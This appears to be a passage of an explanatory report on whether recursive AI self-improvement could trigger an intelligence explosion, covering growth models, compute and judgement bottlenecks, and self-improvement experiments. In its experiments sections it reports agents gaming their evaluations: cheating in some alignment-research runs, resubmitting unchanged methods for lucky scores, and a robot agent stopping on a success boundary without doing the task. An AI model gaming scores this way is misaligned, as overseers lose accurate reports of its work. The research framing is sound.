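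One illustration uses the central values from Chan and colleagues' paper, which give an R of about 1.39, and starts growth at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The smooth equation then reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If progress comes in random improvements of 10% each, the average time is 17 months, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 months, or 14% of the average. If each improvement doubles capability, the standard deviation is 37% of the average. The timing is therefore harder to forecast in a field that depends on a few large breakthroughs than in one with many small improvements.

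Waiting doesn't reduce the forecast's uncertainty relative to the time left. With 10% improvements, the uncertainty is still 14%, or about a week, when an average of two months is left. The uncertainty is much smaller in absolute terms by then, but the time left to act on the forecast has shrunk by the same proportion.

This also assumes that the forecaster knows R exactly. If R is above 1 but could be arbitrarily close to it, the expected wait is infinite, because loops that barely pass the threshold take so long that they dominate the average. The forecaster could then be sure that growth would eventually explode but unable to give a meaningful average date.

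Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell this acceleration from steady exponential growth. The observer sees every improvement, knows the original rate, and must choose between steady growth and one specified rate of acceleration. By their formula, the observer needs roughly 30 improvements of 10% each to be wrong no more than 5% of the time. With the illustrative settings, these take about 11 of the 17 months. If each improvement were 1%, the observer would need about 130 of them but could tell in less than seven months, because more events give more information about the pace. A real observer sees model releases, benchmark scores and company reports, and must also estimate the original rate.

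### From human speed to machine speed

If the generation time can shrink a long way but not to zero, Ord expects growth to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate itself rises. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. The loop reaches its minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
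4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose each pass makes AI 1.5 times as capable and the first takes six months. If every pass took that long, capability would grow 2.25-fold a year. If each pass took 10% less time than the last, and this continued forever, capability would reach infinity after 60 months. If passes shortened at the same rate but could never take less than one month, they would reach that minimum after about 50 months, with capability nearly a thousand times its starting level. Capability would then grow about 130-fold a year, reaching about 57,000 times its starting level at month 60.

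An observer during the second phase would see almost the same curve in both versions, because they differ only in the minimum length of a pass, which has little effect until late. The difference may hardly matter in practice, since a thousandfold gain in a little over four years would be more than enough to transform the field.

The ceiling in the last phase could lie almost anywhere, so an intelligence explosion need not end close to omniscience. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Ord thinks growth might stop well below that level, because silicon chips or neural networks reach their limits or because some skills need training data that nobody has. A process that begins with a weak design might also stall early, for instance if the system becomes too complex to improve further.

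Toby Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he finds one credible, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

### Danger without a threshold

Faster progress could be dangerous even without a threshold or a rising growth rate. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, a laboratory would make a decade of progress every year, whatever its R.

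Ord's reasons for concern apply fully to this case. Safety research, decisions inside companies and the public response would probably not speed up by the same factor. During a six-month safety evaluation, AI would advance as much as it used to in five years. Each new release would be a larger jump, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems before much stronger ones arrived. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years at the old pace, which makes it more likely that one developer would end up far ahead of everyone else.

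Solomonoff had the same worry in 1985. He wrote that with a scientific community a hundred times as large, people might have to absorb in one year as much change as in the previous century, which had brought relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and large computers. He added that countries had used nuclear energy badly despite having had many years to think about it.

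## Could scarce computing, data or human judgement keep the loop below threshold?

Most of the models so far treat labour as the only input to AI research. Laboratories also need chips for experiments and training, training data, and people who can judge what is worth trying. If any of these stays scarce, a laboratory might add millions of automated researchers and get little more done.

In the condition Cunningham and colleagues derive, R depends partly on how much research effort more capable AI adds and partly on how much capability better algorithms add. Each proposed bottleneck reduces one of these effects.

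| Bottleneck | How it would lower R |
|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | Ideas wait for tests, so extra AI labour adds less research effort |
| Human judgement | Ideas wait for people to choose among them, with the same effect |
| Results that are hard to check | AI speeds up only part of the work |
| Computing for training | Better algorithms add little capability unless training runs grow |
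| Data | Better algorithms have too little to learn from |

A bottleneck that reduces every gain by the same fraction may still leave R above 1, but one that becomes more severe as AI improves can push R towards zero.

### Can labour replace chips?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers both cases. If labour L and experiment computing K have equal weight, it is

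research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma, unrelated to Burtsev's σ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and AI then raises labour a hundredfold while experiment computing stays the same. If λ/β is 1.2, the results are:

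| σ | Research effort (start = 1) | Effort added by a further 1% of labour | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.91% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, R was 0.6 before the increase. The same hundredfold increase takes the laboratory over the threshold when σ is 2 but almost stops the loop when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, research effort can never exceed 2, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs.

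Whitfill and Wu derive the general rule. If σ is above 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually stops mattering, and the loop sustains itself if λ/β exceeds 1. If σ equals 1, λ/β multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the loop sustains itself only if ideas get easier to find. But in that case a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

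### Four laboratories, two answers

Nobody can observe σ directly, but companies' spending gives indirect evidence of it. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company will buy many more chips per researcher if chips can easily replace researchers, and will change the ratio very little if they can't. Whitfill and Wu looked for this response at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations, most of them from DeepMind and OpenAI.

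Their first specification uses the raw amount of experiment computing. It gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing are strong substitutes.

The second specification assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models. It therefore uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its computing for experiments divided by the computing needed for a full training run. This gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

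The results differ because, relative to wages, computing became much cheaper but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive as training runs grew. In both specifications, computing took a growing share of spending. That growth suggests companies are substituting computing for labour if its relative price is falling, but that they cannot do without it if the price is rising.

The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. No company has published its experiment computing for every year, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The second specification's very close fit is also little evidence that it is right, because it uses training computing to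 help explain experiment computing, and the assumption makes one exactly three times the other.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as training, rather than a third as much. The two sources may count different things, and an error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed the same over the years, but nobody knows whether it did.

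Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with only DeepMind's data, with only recent years, and without 2024, when AI may have begun to help with research. The two specifications disagreed each time. Although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

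Which specification to choose depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, which can't be determined from spending data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### How fast does AI research get harder?

Even if labour can replace chips, the loop stays below threshold if λ/β is too low. Estimates of this ratio, such as Eth and Davidson's (2025) for Forethought, compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why these estimates are so uncertain. For a chess program, research effort could mean the few people who work on the best programs, or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a new field the small group grows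 much faster, so counting only that group gives a much lower ratio. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming effort made no difference.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ/β depend on how they measure research input. When they use the number of published papers, their central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges are wide. Their other measure is OpenAI's own resources. From late 2022, its computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency grew threefold a year. They give computing a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which makes λ/β about 0.95. This is probably too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from academics, whose numbers and computing have grown more slowly.

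These ratios equal R only if AI labour can do everything that research requires. If σ is 1 and computing keeps its weight of two thirds, labour has a weight of one third, and R is a third of λ/β. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below 1, and the one for OpenAI drops to about 0.3.

More recent figures leave the question open. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.5-fold, for the main stage of training small models, to tenfold, for all methods together, in a study from February 2026. The lowest estimate for the largest models is 2.5-fold. They put growth in research effort at about threefold a year, which implies a λ/β between about 0.8 and 2.1 for the largest models. If labour's weight is one third, even a λ/β of 2.1 would give an R of only 0.7.

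That weight may be changing. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI apparently finds AI labour worth the computing it uses. The estimates assume steady growth, so such a rapid increase also makes them less reliable.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If laboratories could have achieved that gain with 2012's computing budgets, a shortage of training chips would hardly matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. Together, these improvements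 made training less than 10 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total gain below 100 times.

They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing computing between model size and data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiplied it by 2.6. Together these changes made training about 3,360 times as efficient, and the first two account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic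 scale.

A laboratory that couldn't enlarge its training runs would therefore probably gain much less from new algorithms than the historical record suggests. It might also fail to recognise the best ones, because an algorithm that works well only at large scale can look mediocre in a small test.

The figure of 352 is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. A small error in the estimate of how the LSTM improves with scale would change the result considerably. Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of scale dependence in data on published models and judged it negligible. But computing budgets rose steadily over the period those data cover, so it is hard to tell from them whether progress came with time or with scale. The controlled experiments are better evidence that scale matters, but the exact size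 of its effect remains uncertain.

Scale dependence also makes past progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' advantage over LSTMs of the same size grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Because the design never changes, this apparent progress comes entirely from larger training runs. An estimate of λ/β that uses the 63% would wrongly attribute the effect of more computing to research.

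In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training computing multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training computing. With training computing at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Further gains in efficiency add nothing until the laboratory uses more computing for training, so R falls to zero.

They also suggest how progress might continue if the supply of chips stopped growing. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep buying chips. Without that growth, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academics already do. Nobody knows how much improvement they would find.

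### Data that models make for themselves

A shortage of data would weaken the same link between algorithms and capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of that progress is hard to repeat, since a company can filter the bad text out of its training data only once. But it can keep producing examples and practice tasks, with help from AI, for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text.

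In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says that companies at first needed people to write good answers and give reliable feedback. Models such as GPT-3.5 weren't reliable enough to replace them. Once companies had models about as capable as GPT-4, they could use model-written data instead, which was cheaper and much faster to collect. The gain in capability therefore relieved part of the data shortage, which strengthens the loop.

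Training data written by models helps less where answers are hard to check, such as predictions of the results of clinical trials that nobody has run. Scarce data is therefore more likely to confine acceleration to certain skills than to stop it.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect progress in spurts because AI will speed up some parts of the work more than others. Their formula for a job with two necessary parts, whose computing costs add up, shows how a spurt ends:

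1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A is overall efficiency, A1 is the efficiency of the part that AI can't improve, and A2 is the efficiency of the part that it can. Suppose the job takes 100 units of computing, 10 for the first part and 90 for the second. A 1% gain in A2 then raises overall efficiency by 0.9%. As the second part gets cheaper, it accounts for less of the total, and further gains in A2 matter less. If R would be 1.5 with every gain passing through in full, the loop develops like this:

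| Doublings of A2 | Units needed | Overall efficiency | Second part's share of the units | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 90% | 1.35 |
| 1 | 55 | 1.8 | 82% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 69% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 53% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 36% | 0.54 |

The loop starts above the threshold and falls below it during the third doubling. Overall efficiency, which can never exceed 10, stops accelerating even sooner because a shrinking share of each gain reaches the total. During the spurt, someone who looked only at A2 might easily think an intelligence explosion was starting. If a later model could also improve the first part, another spurt would begin.

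### Lambert's "lossy" loop

Lambert argues that human judgement will be the tightest limit. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models already help improve models. But he expects the loop to become less efficient with each cycle, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He gives three reasons.

1. The research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single error score, but users may not find the resulting model more helpful. The best researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities.
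2. Extra agents add less and less. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas. A researcher can direct three or four agents profitably, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that direct other agents to run into the same problem.
3. People decide who gets the chips. A company won't hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to an AI for experiments that nobody supervises. Lambert considers this a small source of friction, but a permanent one.

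An experiment by METR, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, supports the second reason. Agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly. This evidence is limited because the agents' results come from one run on one task.

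A loop can stay above the threshold despite large losses. If each improvement would otherwise lead to two more and friction wastes 40% of them, R is still 1.2. Lambert's argument therefore depends on losses growing as AI improves. He says that repetition gets worse with more agents, but that describes a laboratory adding copies of the same model. A better model might propose more varied ideas and choose between them more wisely. Lambert doubts that AI will produce the new approaches this may require, but he gives no measurement of how quickly its judgement is improving.

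METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. This doesn't refute him, because he had expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step" as laboratories used AI to make the easy improvements first.

### Which shortages would stop the loop?

A shortage can stop the loop only if nothing else can replace the scarce input and the loop can't produce more of it. Data probably doesn't meet both conditions, since better models produce better training examples. Human judgement might not either, if models can learn it, but its scarcity slows the loop until they do. If they never learned it, people would remain a complement to AI labour, and R would fall towards zero, as in the example with σ = 0.5.

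Chips are a stronger candidate, because better software can't manufacture them. Smaller experiments would overcome this limit only if AI kept getting better at learning from them. If researchers could learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many experiments, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that small runs can miss some of the most valuable improvements.

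AI could also choose experiments more carefully. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect selection would produce ten times as many improvements from the same chips. Beyond that, AI would have to find ideas that bring larger gains.

More efficient algorithms let the same chips do more, but this helps less if experiments have to resemble the largest training runs. An efficiency gain that makes each experiment more informative also makes the largest run more powerful, so, according to Whitfill and Wu, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

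The remaining reply is that better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If this growth continued and was enough to keep research effort growing as it has, AI progress could continue at roughly its present pace even if extra AI labour added nothing. A strict need for chips would therefore stop the software loop without stopping AI progress. Progress would accelerate only if the supply of chips grew faster and faster, which would mean building factories, power stations and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States led to at least 20 data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

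## What have systems that improve themselves achieved in experiments?

Since 2025, researchers have run small versions of the feedback loop on real AI systems. An agent changes some code, a test scores the result, and the next round starts from a version that scored well. These loops find improvements, but few researchers have tried to measure whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement, and by how much. Evidence about a critical threshold requires that measurement.

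### Agents that rewrite agents

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has three steps:

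1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. A coding benchmark scores the new agent, which joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is more reliable, because selecting the agent with the highest score favors agents that were lucky on the tasks used to select them.

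The agents had changed their code so that they could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and could make several attempts and choose the best. These changes also helped other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original code, no more than the older model had, and 59.5% with the evolved code. Better software can therefore make a new model more useful, although the agents could not change the model itself.

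*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent, which improves other programs, such as code for training models. AIDE² gives each version of the agent a fixed sum of money to spend on each task and grades its solutions on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers at the company behind AIDE² had developed over two years. One change replaced the full history in each prompt with a short summary, making typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter.

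Some of the seven rewrites may have been accepted by chance, which weakens the evidence of improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that even if none of 99 proposals were better than the original, random variation in the scores would lead a loop like this to accept about four. Two further AIDE² runs accepted two and four. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes independent errors.

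Tests on four benchmarks not used in the selection are more convincing. The final agent beat the original on all four and matched or beat the engineers' agent. But on two of them, the agent from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85, so the second half of the run may have achieved little.

During that run, the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite, using a stronger model than the agents it was rewriting did. Each new round started from the improved agents, but they didn't propose any rewrites themselves.

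### Faster training

A loop can also improve how laboratories train models. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the models then build on the best versions. AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip, 23% faster. That kernel is used to train Gemini, and Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the system improved part of the process that produces its own models.

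Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%. Together with the kernel's own speed-up, this implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, so no improvement to it could have saved much more than that. The kernel was still an important target. A DeepMind researcher told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical parts where a speed-up has as much impact as possible. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in data centres, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing. These gains are useful, but they are totals from separate projects and don't show whether one gain made the next one easier.

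Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch uses a simpler loop. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, tests the result, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of Karpathy's post, reports that the larger model reached the level of GPT-2 after 1.80 hours of training, down from 2.02, and that the agent had found the changes on a model with half as many layers.

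At the historical pace of one doubling every nine months on that measure, a gain of this size would take about six weeks. For two days, the agent therefore made progress much faster than the field had. But it sped up the training of a different model from its own, so the gain did not make the agent better at research.

Much of the work may also have been ordinary tuning. According to *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026), classical optimisation programs consistently beat language-model agents when both choose from a fixed set of settings. The gap narrows substantially when the agent can edit the code freely.

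In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate tuning from real changes to how a model learns. They gave agents ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm, and four hours on one chip to improve each algorithm. A hidden test then scored the model the new code produced, on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm's score and 1 is a perfect result.

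Across 290 attempts, the average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts made the algorithm worse. Claude Opus 5, the best of the six systems, averaged 0.25. These scores understate the systems' performance because a perfect score often requires something no algorithm could achieve, such as predicting every word of a text with certainty.

Of the 263 attempts that changed anything, the 122 that changed the learning method averaged 0.226, while the 141 that adjusted only settings or running time averaged 0.126. Part of this difference may come from the agents, since those given more time to reason were both more likely to change the learning method and more successful overall.

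### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a group of research agents at Anthropic. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in a small model. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results and building on one another's code. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

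Three to five tests measured each behaviour, and a method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. These scores were combined by multiplication, so a method that made no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. Scores climbed steadily on all ten problems. The top methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large.

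The agents' best methods beat the best proposals from experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the team had human ideas. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them, which suggests that they could choose a direction themselves when the target was this clear. The team caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

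In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. The aim was safer behaviour, though, which doesn't by itself make the trained model a better researcher.

### Research without a score to raise

All these agents had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without one. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed what the agent wrote.

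The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also left more than half of the money for model use unspent.

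The agents asked other AI systems dozens of times to review their drafts, and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study. This supports Lambert's view that judgement is scarcer than labour.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, so the failures were probably not specific to one model. Blind review can also mislead, because a developer can afford to submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of recursive self-improvement, put the cost of a paper from an early system called the AI Scientist at about $15.

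### Did the gains grow from round to round?

| System | What it could change | How success was scored | Rounds | Total gain | Gains over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Coding tasks | 80 | 20% to 50% | Continued, with setbacks |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Hidden data on research tasks | 99 | 0.703 to 0.778 | Five accepted changes in the first half, two in the second |
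| autoresearch | A small model's training code | The model's error | About 700 | 11% faster training | Total only |
| Alignment researchers | Training methods | Three to five safety tests | About 150 methods per problem | Improvement on all ten problems | Steady rise |

None of these results shows gains that grew from round to round, and in other experiments the gains clearly shrank. A system for interpreting heart recordings, described in the audit by Chen and colleagues, gained 13.1 points on outside tests in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Another system did best after two rounds, and one of its scores fell from 66 to 58 after the third.

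Shrinking gains don't prove that R is below 1. A system that already solves 93% of a test's tasks can raise its score by at most 7 percentage points, however good it has become at research. Rising scores can also be misleading. In a robotics experiment, the loop kept accepting changes that passed its checks, but the robot never completed its task in 123 rounds. The agent had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching the object.

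### Does a better system make a better improver?

A single run can't show whether a larger gain came from a better agent or from a system that was easier to improve, because the agent and the system it works on change together. Suppose an early agent adds one point to a system and a later agent adds eight points to a different system. The later agent may be better at making improvements, but if the second system was easier to improve, the early agent might have added eight points to it too.

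*Darwin Gödel Machine* compared self-improving agents with a run in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Gains in that run soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at rewriting. But the two runs produced different agents along the way, so they were no longer solving the same problem, which weakens the comparison.

The remedy is a swap test, in which researchers give the old and new improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then compare what each produces. Of the 114 self-improvement studies in the audit, 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 of those claimed that the improver itself had become better. Only four of the 26 ran the swap test with equal budgets, and three of those found the later improver better. The fourth, which tested an early system called STOP, found that self-improvement helped the improver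 when it ran on GPT-4 but not on weaker models. This hints that a self-improvement loop may need some minimum level of model ability to get started.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports one of the clearest positive results. Its original improver added 4.9 points to a system, and a rewritten improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy, almost 50% more. Over five rounds, the gains from the rewritten improver still levelled off, though later and at a higher score.

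The result from AIDE² was less clear. Srikanth and his co-authors let the agent from step 47 take over the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each agent ran three times for 50 steps, starting from the same code. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. They call the result inconclusive and say that enough further runs to settle it would cost too much.

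The agent with the highest score today may not produce the best successors. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which therefore evaluates an agent by the quality of its descendants. Other systems can change more of themselves. According to *RecurSciBench* (2026), HyperAgents can also rewrite its strategy for making improvements, and SIA can update its model's weights as well as the surrounding software.

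### A test across generations

A swap test shows whether the improver got better. To estimate R, researchers also need to know how much harder the work became. They could measure both by giving successive generations of AI the same research budget at several starting points. Starting point 1 would include everything that generation 0 had discovered, and starting point 2 would add the discoveries of generation 1. With invented numbers, the percentage gains in algorithmic efficiency might be:

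| | Starting point 0 | Starting point 1 | Starting point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Generation 1 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Generation 2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 |

The gain rises by 15% per generation down each column, because the researcher improves while the problem stays the same. It falls by a fifth with each step along a row, where the same researcher faces a harder problem. An ordinary experiment would show only the diagonal (10, 9.2 and 8.5), and an observer might wrongly conclude that the AI was getting worse at research.

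R is the ratio of the logarithms of the two effects, here ln 1.15 / ln 1.25, or about 0.63. If each generation were 30% better than the last instead of 15%, R would be about 1.18, and the diagonal would rise from 10 to 10.4 and then 10.8.

Researchers should set the budget as a fixed number of chips for a fixed time, since a limit on agents or tokens would hide the feedback that comes from running more copies on the same chips.

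Later models may also have been trained on earlier discoveries, so generation 2 could do well at starting point 0 by reproducing them. The five cells in the top row and the last column are enough to estimate R, and they avoid this problem because no model there was trained on the discoveries it is supposed to make.

Even five cells would be expensive to test because results vary randomly between runs. If gains typically varied by 30% from one run to another, researchers would need about 60 runs of each generation to detect a 15% difference reliably, whereas AIDE² had three. If every run included training a leading model from scratch, no company could afford the test. Laboratories could do it with small models, but the result might not hold for large ones, because some of the most valuable algorithms show their advantage only at scale.

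AI4AI-Bench already provides roughly one column, because all the systems started from the same code and had the same time and chips. If Chi and colleagues ran it again from the best submissions, they would have a second column and could estimate R for improving training algorithms when a computer can score the result. Research also includes choosing the problem and recognising when a study has failed. To measure those abilities, researchers could give each generation the same unpublished questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and have experts grade the papers without knowing which generation wrote them.

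## How strong is the feedback inside AI companies now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 9%, short of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. That puts R at about 0.6. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two estimates are compatible because a loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress.

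### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham's group write R as the product of three numbers:

1. *The return to research*, λ/β. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
2. *The response of research effort to capability*, the fraction by which one more ECI point raises research effort. They found almost no direct evidence on this.
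3. *The response of capability to efficiency*. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying training computing by e (about 2.7) raises the index by about 6.5 points. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency would do the same.

R therefore reaches 1 when the second number is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

To estimate the second number, they start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume AI gave engineers no uplift then. Sixteen ECI points later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point, or ln 4 / 16 = 0.087 on the logarithmic scale the model uses. This makes R 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

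The assumption of no uplift at the start hardly matters. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR (2026) found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. If Anthropic's engineers had started with the same slowdown, the gain per point would be about 10% instead of 9%.

Other inputs matter much more:

| Change to the inputs | Effort gained per ECI point | R |
|---|---|---|
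| None | 9% | 0.56 |
| λ/β is 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |
| λ/β is 0.8 | 9% | 0.45 |
| The uplift is twofold | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| The uplift is 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| Labour makes up only a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.19 |

Published estimates of algorithmic progress imply a range of 0.8 to 2.1 for the largest models. At 2.1, 9% per point would already be enough. The last three rows are at least as plausible. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that an uplift in people's own work adds less to research as a whole, because research also needs computing.

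### An average can hide a rise

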